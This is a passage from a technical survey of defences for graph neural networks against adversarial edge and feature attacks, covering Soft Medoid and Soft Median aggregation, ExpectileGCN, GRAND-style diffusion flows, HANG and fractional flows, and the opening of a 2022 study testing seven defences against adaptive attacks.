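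They found the same pattern in simulated data, using 50 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution. A Soft Medoid with a high temperature did better than the exact medoid against outliers at distance 1,000, because it averaged over all the clean points, but it could do worse against outliers at distance 10. In the table, the Soft Median at $T = 1$ likewise beats the plain median when the false neighbours are at 9 and loses to it when they are at 2.5.

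An attacker who can only rewire edges has to pick neighbours from existing nodes, so extreme values are seldom available. The breakdown point describes a worst case that such an attacker usually can't reach, and it is of little use for judging robustness to the moderate attacks they can carry out.

The Soft Median fails abruptly once true neighbours are no longer the majority. With four false neighbours at 9, the estimate is still 1.02, but with five it jumps to about 5.4. For a node with one or two links, one or two false edges may be enough to cause this failure.

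### What improved by a factor of 3, 5.5 and 8

Geisler and colleagues report that their method improves robustness by a factor of 3 on Cora ML, 5.5 on Citeseer and 8 for low-degree nodes. These factors compare certificates rather than accuracies under attack. A certificate guarantees with high probability that no change of a given size made after training (evasion) alters a prediction. The certificates apply to a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the graph, not to a single run of the model.

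Let $R(r_a, r_d)$ be the share of test nodes that the vote classifies correctly and for which the certificate covers any $r_a$ added and $r_d$ deleted edges. The score, which the paper calls accumulated certifications, is the sum of these shares over all sizes of attack except zero:

$$AC = \sum_{(r_a, r_d) \neq (0,0)} R(r_a, r_d).$$

The factors of 3 and 5.5 apply only to added edges. On Cora ML the score rose from 0.21 for a GCN to 0.66, and on Citeseer from 0.11 to 0.60. A score of about 0.66 would result, for example, if two thirds of the nodes were certified against one added edge and none against two. Among correctly classified nodes on Cora ML, the average number of added edges the certificate covered rose from 0.25 to 0.89, which is still less than one edge per node.

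The gain was small for deleted edges, from 4.42 to 4.91 on Cora ML, because a GCN is already fairly robust to deletions. The factor of 8 is the largest gain over a GCN among low-degree nodes, counting additions and deletions together.

The choice of baseline also matters. APPNP has no special defence and spreads its predictions through the graph using a method related to Google's PageRank. It scored 0.39 for added edges on Cora ML, and the best Soft Medoid model scored 1.7 times as high.

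All three factors also come from combining two methods. Before training, graph diffusion convolution (GDC) replaces the adjacency matrix with a denser one that links each node to others a few steps away. (GDC is unrelated to diffusion GRAND.) This gives low-degree nodes more neighbours for a robust average to use. GDC alone did not help, scoring 0.20 against the GCN's 0.21. The only Soft Medoid in the table without GDC also scored 0.21, but its temperature of 50 makes it nearly a mean. The table therefore doesn't show how much a lower-temperature Soft Medoid achieves without GDC.

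Robustness also costs some accuracy on the clean graph:

| Model on Cora ML | Score, added edges | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.21 | 82.3% |
| Dimension-wise median with GDC | 0.32 | 80.1% |
| Medoid with GDC | 0.51 | 72.4% |
| Soft Medoid with GDC, $T = 1$ | 0.52 | 82.3% |
| Soft Medoid with GDC, $T = 0.5$ | 0.60 | 79.5% |
| Soft Medoid with GDC, $T = 0.2$ | 0.66 | 77.0% |

At $T = 1$ the Soft Medoid is as robust as the exact medoid and ten points more accurate, which is the best argument for softening the estimate. Below $T = 0.2$ robustness falls again, probably because the average then depends on a single neighbour.

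The Soft Medoid can be less robust than the GCN to attacks on features. When the attacker changed a paper's words instead of its links, the same kind of score was 2.90 for the Soft Medoid at $T = 0.2$, compared with 5.73 for the GCN. A different normalisation with $T = 10$ raised the Soft Medoid's score to 7.15 but lost the protection against added edges.

### Accuracy under attack in the 2020 experiments

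The paper also reports results under ordinary attacks, all computed on a GCN and then transferred to the other models. Under a PGD evasion attack that changed 25% of Cora ML's edges, the GCN reached 61.9% accuracy and the Soft Medoid with GDC at $T = 0.2$ reached 71.9%. At a budget of 10%, the gap was smaller, at about three points (72.4% against 75.5%). Local evasion attacks with Nettack on the same graph failed on 18% of targets for the GCN and 62% for the Soft Medoid.

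The results for poisoning are weaker. Metattack with a 25% budget reduced the GCN's accuracy to 38.3% and the Soft Medoid's to 47.4%. SVD GCN, an older defence that replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, did slightly better at 49.6%. At a 10% budget it reached 69.9%, compared with 64.1% for the Soft Medoid. Kipf and Welling's MLP, which doesn't use edges, reached 55.1% on the original Cora with the same number of labels per class. The graph and the split differ, but an MLP might well have beaten both defences at the 25% budget.

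A robust average limits how far false neighbours move a representation, but it has a weakness against poisoning because the model still learns its weight matrices from the altered graph. Metattack does its damage largely through these learned weights.

### Soft Median on graphs of up to 111 million nodes

In 2021, Geisler and colleagues knew of no earlier defence that scaled much beyond PubMed's 20,000 nodes. They tested the Soft Median on ogbn-arxiv, Products (2.4 million nodes) and Papers100M (111 million nodes). For the largest graph, they built it into PPRGo, a GNN that replaces repeated message passing with a single weighted average over the nodes most relevant to the target. Attacking and defending Papers100M then took 11 gigabytes of memory. They estimate that traditional methods would need about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes).

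Their detailed comparison of defences is on Cora ML, with global evasion attacks transferred from a GCN. With PR-BCD changing 10% of the edges, the accuracies were as follows:

| Model | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7% | 64.5% |
| PPRGo | 82.6% | 70.0% |
| SVD GCN | 78.1% | 72.4% |
| Soft Median with GDC | 82.4% | 75.2% |
| Soft Medoid with GDC | 81.9% | 76.1% |
| Soft Median with PPRGo | 82.1% | 77.0% |

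The Soft Median needs less computation than the Soft Medoid and does about as well. The best model beats the GCN by 12.5 points, but PPRGo with its ordinary mean already gains 5.5 of them. Some of this 5.5-point gain may be real robustness, and some may arise because PPRGo differs from the model that the attack targets.

Their Citeseer results show a sign of that mismatch. In a PGD attack on 25% of the edges, the newer margin-based loss cut the GCN's accuracy to 49.6%, compared with 56.5% under cross-entropy. Cross-entropy did more damage to the Soft Median with GDC, leaving it at 61.7%, compared with 64.9% under the newer loss. The two models are evidently most vulnerable to different edges. The paper advises testing any defence with adaptive attacks, which Mujkanovic and colleagues later did for the Soft Median.

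On Products, changing about 2% of the edges lowered an undefended GNN's accuracy to below 60%, roughly the level of an MLP. The Soft Median with GDC had slightly lower clean accuracy because memory limits required a smaller network, but it beat most baselines once the attack budget exceeded 1%.

The Soft Median's largest gains were against local evasion attacks. On Products, with a budget of 50% of the target's degree, the attack succeeded on around 90% of targets for undefended models and on 1% for the Soft Median with PPRGo. On Papers100M, with a budget of 25%, success fell from around 90% to 30%. The attack differentiates through PPRGo, including the Soft Median version, so it needs no surrogate and gives better evidence than a transfer attack. At both budgets, though, the false neighbours remain a minority by count, so the tests don't cover attacks beyond the breakdown point.

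Inside the network, however, the Soft Median's output moved only about 20% less than the GCN's weighted sum under a PGD evasion attack on 25% of the edges. This is a modest improvement for an estimate with the best possible breakdown point, and the running example would lead us to expect it if most of the false neighbours are moderate outliers.

Hou and colleagues later ran PR-BCD evasion attacks on ogbn-arxiv. The Soft Median's accuracy was 65.1% at a 1% budget and 50.1% at 10%, compared with 63.1% and 41.8% for the GCN. Its clean accuracy was 71.2%, so it lost 21 points at the larger budget. Hou and colleagues link its performance to ℓ1 smoothing, which gave similar results.

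### ExpectileGCN

A more recent alternative to the mean has a different purpose. Zhu and Lan (2026), in *Graph Representation Learning via Adaptive Expectile Aggregation*, designed ExpectileGCN mainly to extract more information from graphs with heterophily, though they also report improved robustness. For each coordinate it computes

$$r = \arg\min_{u} \sum_{j} w_j\, \bigl|\tau - \mathbf 1\{x_j \le u\}\bigr|\,(x_j - u)^2,$$

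where $w_j$ is the edge weight. Squared deviations above $u$ count with a factor $\tau$ and those below it with $1-\tau$. At $\tau = 0.5$ this is the mean; towards 1 it approaches the maximum and towards 0 the minimum. The model learns one value of $\tau$ per layer. Computing $r$ takes a few passes over the edges (three in their experiments), so it is cheaper than the Soft Medoid in large neighbourhoods.

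The expectile is not robust in the breakdown-point sense. Because it squares the deviations, one false neighbour can still move the result arbitrarily far at any fixed $\tau$ between 0 and 1. In the running example with $\tau = 0.1$, three false neighbours at 9 give 1.5, far better than the mean's 4.0. But three at −7, equally far away on the other side, give −5.75, where the mean would be −2. A low $\tau$ protects against high outliers but increases exposure to low ones, and an attacker who knows $\tau$ can place false neighbours on the more exposed side.

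Zhu and Lan tested robustness on 13 graphs by adding random noise to the features, deleting up to 60% of the edges within classes and adding edges between classes, up to 60% of the original number. Across 32 combinations of these changes, ExpectileGCN had the best average rank of six models, at 1.88. JacobiConv, a GNN with learned filters and no special defence, came second with 2.53, a GNN that uses the dimension-wise median had 3.83, and the GCN had 4.76. This test did not include the Soft Medoid, which had the worst average rank of nine models on clean graphs.

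These changes are large, but no attacker optimised them. They resemble the random class-mixing that did a GCN far less harm than Metattack in Zügner and Günnemann's poisoning experiments. Zhu and Lan don't specify whether the changes came before or after training, so the results can't be classified as poisoning or evasion. The number of combinations suggests that they all included feature noise, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the edges. ExpectileGCN may cope well with noisy graphs, but its resistance to a deliberate attack is untested.

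## Graph Neural Diffusion and its successors: stability from differential equations

While the Soft Medoid and the Soft Median change how a layer weighs a node's neighbours, Diffusion GRAND, by Chamberlain and colleagues, replaces the stack of layers with a differential equation. The equation describes node features flowing along the edges in continuous time, as heat does. Mathematicians know a good deal about when solutions of such equations stay close together, and several later papers use that knowledge to argue that a GNN built this way resists attacks.

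"Diffusion" here means the spread of heat. Generative diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from data, are a different technique. *Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (2025) uses one as a defence, treating an attack as a kind of noise and cleaning it from the graph.

### Message passing as heat flow

Heat flows from hot to cold, and it flows faster where the difference is larger. In diffusion GRAND the features of node $i$ change at the rate

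$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_{j} a(x_i, x_j)\,(x_j - x_i),$$

where the sum runs over the neighbours of $i$. The weight $a(x_i, x_j)$ sets how fast features flow along an edge. It comes from a trained attention function, as in a graph attention network (GAT), and the weights at any one node sum to 1. For all nodes together the equation reads

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \left(A(X) - I\right)X,$$

with the weights collected in the matrix $A(X)$. A trained encoder turns the input features into $X(0)$, the flow runs until a time $T$, and a trained decoder predicts the classes from $X(T)$. In the linear version the attention weights stay fixed during the flow. In the nonlinear version the model recomputes them as the features change.

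A numerical solver computes the flow in steps, and these steps take the place of layers. The simplest solver, the explicit Euler method with step size $\tau$, computes

$$x_i^{(k+1)} = (1-\tau)\,x_i^{(k)} + \tau \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j^{(k)} .$$

With $\tau = 1$, each step replaces the node's features by a weighted mean of its neighbours' features, which is ordinary message passing. With a smaller $\tau$, the node keeps part of its own value. Because the steps share the same trained weights, the model has only 70,000 parameters on ogbn-arxiv, compared with 143,000 for a GCN.

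In the running example, suppose the node starts at 1, all the weights are equal, and the neighbours (five honest ones and three false ones at 9) stay fixed. The node's value is then $4 - 3e^{-t}$, which is 2.9 at time 1 and 3.85 at time 3. It approaches 4.0, the same corrupted mean that a GCN computes in one step.

Attention could reduce the influence of the false neighbours, but this is not guaranteed. Diffusion GRAND makes $a_{ij}$ proportional to $\exp\left((W_K x_i)^\top (W_Q x_j)/d_k\right)$, where $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are trained matrices and $d_k$ is a constant. The score inside the exponential is a product rather than a distance, and with a single feature it reduces to $c\,x_i x_j$ for some trained number $c$. If $c = 1$, the neighbours at 9 receive over 99.9% of the weight and the weighted mean rises to 9.0. If $c = -1$, they receive almost none and the mean is 0.98, but false neighbours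 at −7 would then receive nearly all the weight.

### What stability meant in 2021

Chamberlain and colleagues designed the model to work at greater depth, not to resist attacks. Repeated averaging tends to make the features of all nodes alike, a problem called over-smoothing that limits most GNNs to a few layers. In their experiment, a GCN's accuracy fell by 50% beyond four layers, while diffusion GRAND kept its accuracy as they extended the diffusion. On the clean Cora graph, the linear version reached 84.7% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for the GCN.

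Graph Neural Diffusion discusses two kinds of stability. The first is the stability of the numerical solver. The explicit Euler method is stable for step sizes between 0 and 1, and implicit methods, which solve a system of equations for the next state, are stable at any step size. The second is the stability of the diffusion equation's solutions. A solution $x(t)$ is stable if, for every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a $\delta > 0$ such that any other solution starting within $\delta$ of it stays within $\epsilon$ of it forever. Chamberlain and colleagues link this second property to robustness in machine learning, but the definition compares solutions on the same graph, so it covers small changes to the initial features and not changes to the edges.

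They also prove that each feature stays within the range of its initial values across the graph. This gives little protection against false neighbours, because their values count towards that range. In the running example, the range extends to 9, and an ordinary weighted mean also stays within it.

### Heat flow on a slightly different graph

*On the Robustness of Graph Neural Diffusion to Topology Perturbations* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to edges, using an intuition from heat flow on a smooth surface. The amount of heat that travels between two points in a given time is an average over all the paths between them. Altering a small region of the surface changes only the paths through that region, so the amount of heat should change little.

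For graphs they use the normalised Laplacian, $\Delta = D^{-1/2}(D - W)D^{-1/2}$, where $W$ is the matrix of edge weights and $D$ the diagonal matrix of degrees. The plain heat flow is $d\varphi/dt = -\Delta\varphi$, with solution $\varphi(t) = e^{-t\Delta}\varphi(0)$. An attacker changes $W$ to $\tilde W = W + E$, which leads to a different solution $\tilde\varphi$. Proposition 1 has the following form:

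$$\text{if } \varepsilon = \lVert E\rVert = o(1) \text{ and } D, \tilde D \text{ are invertible, then } \lVert \varphi(t) - \tilde\varphi(t)\rVert = O(\varepsilon).$$

The condition $o(1)$ means that the result applies as the change to the graph shrinks towards zero. The change in the output then shrinks at least in proportion.

On an unweighted graph, an attack cannot be arbitrarily small. Flipping one edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ puts $+1$ or $-1$ in two entries of $E$ and leaves the rest at 0. The eigenvalues of this matrix are $1$, $-1$ and zeros, so its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, is 1. Three flips at the same node give $\sqrt 3$, or about 1.73. Any attack that flips at least one edge has a norm of at least 1, so for edge flips the premise holds only when the attacker does nothing. It can hold on a weighted graph, for example if the weights are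 measurements with small errors.

The proof gives a more useful inequality, because it depends on the change in the Laplacian and not directly on $E$. Let $\eta = \lVert \Delta - \tilde\Delta \rVert$. Since $\lVert e^{-t\Delta}\rVert$ is at most 1, the inequality implies

$$\left\lVert e^{-t\Delta} - e^{-t\tilde\Delta}\right\rVert \le t\,\eta\, e^{t\eta}.$$

The Laplacian scales down each edge according to the degrees of its two endpoints, so adding an edge between high-degree nodes changes it less. If an attacker joins two nodes of degree 5 that share no neighbours and whose neighbours also have degree 5, $\eta$ is about 0.18 and the bound at time 1 is about 0.21. If all these degrees are 2 instead, the bound at time 1 is about 0.55. The left-hand side cannot exceed 1 for any two graphs, so the bound is informative only while $t\eta$ is below about 0.57. At time 3, $t\eta$ exceeds that limit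 after a single new edge between the degree-2 nodes.

Even a bound of 0.21 guarantees little for any one node, because it applies to the whole graph. If each of Cora's 2,708 nodes has features of size 1, their combined size (the square root of the sum of squares) is 52. The bound therefore allows a total change of about 11, and all of it could be at the target node.

The claim that heat flow is inherently robust has two further limits. First, the proof also derives a bound that shrinks exponentially over time, but it assumes that all the Laplacian's eigenvalues are positive. A graph Laplacian always has an eigenvalue of 0, so heat flow does not erase the effect of an attack in this way. Second, a similar bound holds for a GCN. If its averaging matrix $\hat A$ changes by $\eta$, then two rounds of averaging, $\hat A^2$, change by at most $2\eta$. The theory therefore supports only the conclusion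 that small changes in edge weights have small effects, and gives no reason to expect heat flow to be more robust than ordinary averaging.

### Flows that slow down where features differ

Song and colleagues also propose two other flows, which they adapt from image processing, where similar equations remove noise without blurring outlines. Both depend on a node's roughness, $r_u = \sqrt{\sum_v (x_v - x_u)^2}$, which is large when the node differs sharply from its neighbours. Leaving out constants and degree terms, the mean-curvature flow is

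$$\frac{dx_u}{dt} = \sum_v w_{uv}\left(\frac{1}{r_u} + \frac{1}{r_v}\right)(x_v - x_u),$$

and the Beltrami flow multiplies the right-hand side by a further $1/r_u$. Here $w_{uv}$ is the attention weight. Features spread quickly through smooth regions and slowly across sharp boundaries, which are more likely to separate different classes.

The running example shows the effect. Suppose the target is at 1, all attention weights are 1, and each false neighbour agrees with its other neighbours, so that its roughness comes only from the false edge. The three false neighbours then contribute the following amounts to the target's rate of change:

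| Flow | Three at 9 | Three at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 24 | 4.5 |
| Mean curvature | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Beltrami | 0.34 | 1.8 |

A neighbour's pull on the target grows in proportion to its distance under heat flow. Under mean-curvature flow, the pull levels off because the roughness grows as fast as the difference. Under Beltrami flow, it falls with distance, so moderate outliers do more harm than extreme ones, as with the Soft Median. But the extra factor $1/r_u$ weakens the pull of clean neighbours by the same proportion, so it delays the target's movement without changing where the target would end up if its neighbours stayed fixed.

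The neural version has another property that may matter more. Its weight on each edge is the product of two softmax functions, one for attention and one for roughness. If both run over a node's neighbours, each set of weights sums to 1, but the products sum to much less. With $d$ equally weighted neighbours, they sum to $1/d$, so a node with eight neighbours moves only an eighth as fast as under heat flow. In the running example, the node would reach 1.35 at time 1 instead of 2.9, even if the model could not tell the false neighbours from the honest ones. Part of the flow's robustness may therefore come from relying less on neighbours in general.

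### Injection attacks on heat and Beltrami flows

The main experiments of Song and colleagues are evasion attacks by node injection. The attacker computes the new nodes and their features against a GCN and transfers them to the other models. One attack is TDGIA and the other is SPEIT, the winning entry in the KDD Cup 2020 competition. The limits are 50 new nodes and 50 edges on Cora and Citeseer, and 300 of each on PubMed. The test nodes are those with few links, which are the easiest to attack, and the models do not see them during training. The table gives accuracy in per cent without an attack and under SPEIT (evasion):

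| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, SPEIT | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, SPEIT | PubMed, clean | PubMed, SPEIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat flow | 78.9 | 38.7 | 69.5 | 23.0 | 86.3 | 40.8 |
| Diffusion GRAND | 74.9 | 55.7 | 69.5 | 39.9 | 88.9 | 39.4 |
| Mean-curvature flow | 76.0 | 60.7 | 70.5 | 65.4 | 88.5 | 87.1 |
| Beltrami flow | 75.9 | 61.9 | 70.1 | 66.5 | 86.9 | 86.7 |
| GAT | 79.7 | 38.1 | 69.8 | 26.0 | 84.9 | 40.9 |
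| GNNGuard | 79.4 | 78.5 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 84.8 | 84.4 |

Plain heat flow, which Proposition 1 covers, did about as badly as the GAT. It scored higher than the GAT under TDGIA on Cora, 60.3% against 35.6%, but APPNP reached 60.5% without a differential equation. The mean-curvature and Beltrami flows were far more robust, so the benefit comes from what they add to heat flow. GNNGuard, a defence that reduces or removes the weight of suspicious edges, did better still on Cora and Citeseer.

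Some of the paper's smaller experiments suggest that slower diffusion explains part of the gain. Song and colleagues gave heat flow a single trainable constant for its overall speed, and its accuracy under the same SPEIT evasion attack on Citeseer was 54.6%. They also tested a flow that multiplies the differences by the node's roughness, and so speeds up at sharp boundaries. This flow should have failed badly if slowing down at boundaries were essential, but its accuracy under the same attack was still 63.8%, only slightly less than that of the mean-curvature flow.

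The third experiment modified existing nodes and edges on Cora. With 80% of the edges flipped at random and tiny changes to the features of 80% of the nodes, the Beltrami flow still reached 72.3%, less than four points below its clean accuracy. A model that withstands so much random rewiring probably makes little use of the edges. Larger feature changes, of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, cut its accuracy to 40.3%. The paper doesn't specify whether this test is evasion or poisoning.

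Song and colleagues also ran adaptive evasion attacks, which they call white-box. SPEIT reduced the Beltrami flow's accuracy on Cora to 49.0%, thirteen points lower than under the transfer attack, but on PubMed its accuracy held at 85.1%. GNNGuard's accuracy on Cora averaged 80.2%, slightly higher than without an attack, which suggests that the attacks failed to find its weak points.

### HANG: conserving energy

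The same research group soon argued that stability alone does not make a model robust. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks*, discuss Lyapunov stability, which means that solutions starting near an equilibrium stay near it. They give a simple flow with two coordinates:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -5x_2 .$$

Every solution converges to zero, so the flow is stable. Suppose a node's class depends on $x_2$, and the node starts at (0, 1). An attacker moves it slightly, to (0.1, 1). At time 3, $x_1$ is about 0.005 and $x_2$ about 0.0000003, so what remains of the attacker's change is about 16,000 times larger than what remains of the original signal. The attacked and unattacked versions of the node have moved closer together, but so have the classes, which makes them hard for a classifier to separate. Zhao and colleagues prove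 that diffusion GRAND collapses in this way if its damping is stronger than in the original model, with every node's features shrinking to zero.

Conserving some quantity is one way to prevent such a collapse. GraphCON, which Rusch and colleagues published in 2022, treats the nodes as coupled oscillators:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = Y, \qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = \sigma\big(F(X)\big) - \gamma X - \alpha Y .$$

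$F$ is a trained function that combines neighbours, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, $Y$ holds the velocities of the features, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ control the restoring force and the damping. Under particular settings, the flow conserves the average squared difference between the features of linked nodes, so the features cannot all become alike.

HANG, the model of Zhao and colleagues, generalises this idea with Hamiltonian mechanics, the part of physics that describes motion through a system's total energy. Each node has a position $q$, which holds its features, and a momentum $p$ of the same size. A neural network computes one number from the whole graph, the energy $H(q,p)$, and the features evolve by

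$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

The energy stays constant because the two terms in its rate of change cancel:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\cdot\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\cdot\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0 .$$

In the basic version, $H$ is the norm of the output of two GCN layers with a tanh between them. A variant, HANG-quad, restricts the form of the energy so that the flow can also be Lyapunov stable, around many local equilibria instead of one.

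Zhao and colleagues argue that HANG is robust because an attacker disturbs only a few nodes, while the conserved energy belongs to the whole graph, so the system absorbs the disturbance. However, the GCN layers inside $H$ use the graph's edges, so a false edge changes the energy function itself. Energy is then conserved separately on the clean graph and on the altered one, which does not limit the difference between them. Conservation is also a weak constraint, because it fixes only one number computed from all the positions and momenta, of which Cora has about 350,000 with 64 features per node.

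The solver used in HANG's experiments, which takes three explicit Euler steps of size 1, does not conserve energy. For a simple oscillator with $H = (q^2 + p^2)/2$, each step doubles the energy, so three steps multiply it by eight. Zhao and colleagues also tried a solver designed to respect conservation. With it, HANG's accuracy on Citeseer under a PGD injection attack (evasion) was 70.6%, compared with 72.3% for the Euler method. If conservation were the main cause of HANG's robustness, this solver should have improved accuracy.

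The tanh function may matter more. Its derivative is close to zero for large inputs. An injected neighbour with extreme features pushes the units that receive its input into this range, and contributions that pass through those units almost vanish, while those through unaffected neighbours remain. This would limit outliers much as a robust average does. The paper does not include a version without tanh, so this explanation is untested.

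### HANG under attack

HANG was much more accurate than the other flows in the HANG paper's tests. The next table gives percentage accuracy on Cora under injection attacks at inference (evasion), limited to 60 new nodes and 20 edges. The PGD version places the new nodes at random and optimises their features, while TDGIA also chooses where to attach them.

| Model | Clean | PGD, transfer | PGD, white-box | TDGIA, transfer | TDGIA, white-box |
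|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANG | 87.1 | 78.4 | 67.7 | 79.8 | 64.5 |
| HANG-quad | 79.7 | 79.1 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 77.4 |
| GraphCON | 86.3 | 42.8 | 42.1 | 43.0 | 19.0 |
| Beltrami flow | 86.1 | 40.0 | 37.2 | 39.1 | 15.5 |
| Diffusion GRAND | 87.5 | 39.7 | 36.0 | 41.8 | 14.7 |
| GCN | 88.3 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 33.1 | 33.1 |

Diffusion GRAND was only slightly better than the GCN under the transfer attacks and far worse under white-box TDGIA. This is strong evidence that heat flow is not robust in itself. HANG lost 11 to 15 further points when the attacker could see the model, but stayed far ahead of the rest.

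HANG-quad's accuracy barely changed under any attack in the table, though it lost more than seven points of clean accuracy. In a test with larger budgets and a stronger injection method, MetaGIA (transfer, evasion), it still reached 78.1% on Cora with 80 new nodes. With 120, its accuracy fell to 18.2%, while HANG's was 73.6%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that adding Lyapunov stability helps only against small changes.

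The same experiments show that these attacks are far from the worst case. When the number of injected nodes increased from 80 to 200, the Beltrami flow's accuracy under MetaGIA rose from 33.6% to 64.4%. An attacker with the larger budget could have injected only 80 nodes, so the search must have missed stronger attacks. The experiments on RUNG have since tested HANG and GraphCON against adaptive edge attacks.

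The poisoning results are less favourable to basic HANG. Zhao and colleagues trained the models on graphs that Metattack had already altered, which they took from a public library, so the attack had no knowledge of HANG. On Polblogs, a network of political blogs, with 25% of the edges changed (poisoning), the accuracies were as follows:

| Model | No change | 25% of edges changed |
|---|---|---|
| HANG | 94.8% | 65.8% |
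| HANG-quad | 94.6% | 86.9% |
| Diffusion GRAND | 95.6% | 67.7% |
| GraphCON | 93.1% | 58.7% |
| Beltrami flow | 85.1% | 51.4% |
| Pro-GNN | 93.2% | 63.2% |
| GCN | 95.7% | 49.2% |

HANG did slightly worse than diffusion GRAND here, although it conserves energy and diffusion GRAND generally does not. HANG-quad was clearly the best, the reverse of the pattern under large injection attacks. Pro-GNN, a defence that learns a cleaned-up graph during training, fell between the two GRAND-like flows and the GCN. On PubMed, poisoning with the same budget left HANG unchanged at 85.1%, while the GCN fell from 87.2% to 75.5%. Diffusion GRAND lost only 1.4 points, and Pro-GNN was ahead of all of them at 86.7%.

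HANG-quad also led in a Nettack poisoning test on Cora that targeted nodes with more than ten links. After five changes per target, it classified 68.8% of the targets correctly, compared with 64.3% for Pro-GNN, 60.1% for HANG and 58.0% for diffusion GRAND. However, the paper describes the changes as affecting only features, in which case the test does not measure robustness to false edges.

### Fractional derivatives: a flow with memory

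An ordinary derivative depends only on what a system is doing now. Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Coupling Graph Neural Networks with Fractional Order Continuous Dynamics*, replace it by a fractional derivative, which depends on the system's whole history. For an order $\beta$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$D_t^{\beta} f(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(1-\beta)}\int_0^t (t-s)^{-\beta} f'(s)\,ds ,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. At $\beta = 1$ the definition becomes the ordinary derivative. The method applies to existing flows without adding trained parameters. Fractional diffusion GRAND, for example, follows $D_t^\beta X = (A(X) - I)X$.

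The solver shows what memory means in practice. With steps of size $h$, it computes

$$X_{k+1} = X_0 + \sum_{m=0}^{k} c_m\,F(X_{k-m}), \qquad c_m = \frac{h^\beta}{\Gamma(\beta+1)}\Big((m+1)^\beta - m^\beta\Big),$$

where $F$ is the right-hand side of the flow and $c_m$ is the weight of the update made $m$ steps before the latest one. Each new state starts again from the initial features $X_0$ and adds a weighted sum of all past updates. For $\beta = 1$ and $h = 1$, every update has a weight of 1. For $\beta = 0.5$, the latest has a weight of 1.13, the one before it 0.47 and the one before that 0.36. Older updates fade, while the initial features keep their full weight.

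A fractional flow therefore approaches the neighbours' average more slowly over long times. In the running example, with fixed neighbours and equal weights, the target reaches about 3.1 at time 3 with $\beta = 0.5$, compared with 3.85 under ordinary heat flow. The fractional result is closer to the honest range but still far outside it.

Kang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. They use a known bound on the change in the output, which is proportional to $\varepsilon E_\beta(LT^\beta)$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the disturbance, which must be small enough, and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the flow, the most by which $F$ can magnify a difference between two inputs. The Mittag-Leffler function $E_\beta$ generalises the exponential, with $E_1(z) = e^z$. They prove that the bound shrinks as $\beta$ falls, provided that $L < 1$ and $T$ is large enough.

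The condition on $L$ is a serious problem because linear diffusion GRAND does not satisfy it. In the 2021 paper's basic equation no node links to itself, so every diagonal entry of $A - I$ is −1, and the matrix's eigenvalues sum to $-n$ for $n$ nodes. One of them is 0, so at least one of the others must be larger than 1 in magnitude, and $L$ must be too. The effect of $\beta$ then reverses. At $T = 10$ and $L = 0.9$, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 reduces $E_\beta(LT^\beta)$ from about 8,100 to 6,600, but at $L = 1.1$ the same change raises it from about 60,000 to 360,000. Even where the condition holds, a smaller upper bound does not prove that the actual change is smaller. The theorem is therefore a poor explanation for any robustness seen in experiments, and the slower approach to the neighbours' average is more plausible.

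The measured gains are still large at high attack budgets. The table shows accuracy on Cora in per cent, first for the ordinary flow and then for its fractional version. Metattack is a poisoning attack, again using ready-made graphs, and the PGD injection is a transfer attack at inference (evasion).

| Flow | Metattack, 5% of edges | Metattack, 25% of edges | PGD injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion GRAND | 79.0 → 78.8 | 55.3 → 64.5 | 36.8 → 56.4 |
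| Beltrami flow | 77.7 → 76.1 | 62.3 → 67.6 | 63.9 → 69.5 |
| GraphCON | 77.9 → 77.8 | 53.2 → 65.3 | 48.4 → 56.7 |

At a 5% poisoning budget, the fractional versions had no advantage over the ordinary ones. At 25%, their advantage was between 5 and 12 points, and the GCN reached only 47.5%. Kang and colleagues also found that accuracy under injection attacks (evasion) fell as $\beta$ rose towards 1. In a white-box test of the same kind of attack on a graph of Amazon products, fractional GraphCON reached 71.6% accuracy under PGD, while the ordinary version reached 13.1%.

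The Beltrami flow's results show how much such comparisons depend on the setup. Under PGD injection on Cora (evasion), with the same limits on nodes and edges, its accuracy was 40.0% in the HANG paper and 63.9% in the fractional one. The more robust version was less accurate on the clean graph, at 79.1% compared with 86.1%. An MLP trained on the same split would help show how much of this robustness comes from relying less on the edges, but none of the three robustness papers includes one.

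## The 2022 test of seven defences against adaptive attacks

Most of the results so far come from attacks computed against a different model, usually a GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues measured how much robustness remains when the attacker targets the defence itself. Researchers had already tested defences for image classifiers this way. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting manipulated images, and a year later Athalye and colleagues broke seven of the nine defences they studied. Such adaptive attacks then became standard for images, but not for graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 papers that proposed a robust GNN, and virtually none had used one.

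### Seven defences, chosen in advance

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* sorts the 49 defences by method and picks seven that cover the main types, favouring highly cited papers with public code. The seven were chosen before any experiments were run, so they could not have been picked for performing badly.

| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Jaccard GCN | Removes edges between nodes whose features overlap too little |
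| SVD GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation |
| Pro-GNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph together with the model |
| Random-propagation GRAND | Hides the features of random nodes during training |
| GNNGuard | Cuts or down-weights edges between dissimilar nodes in each layer |
| RGCN | Represents nodes as normal distributions and gives uncertain features less weight |
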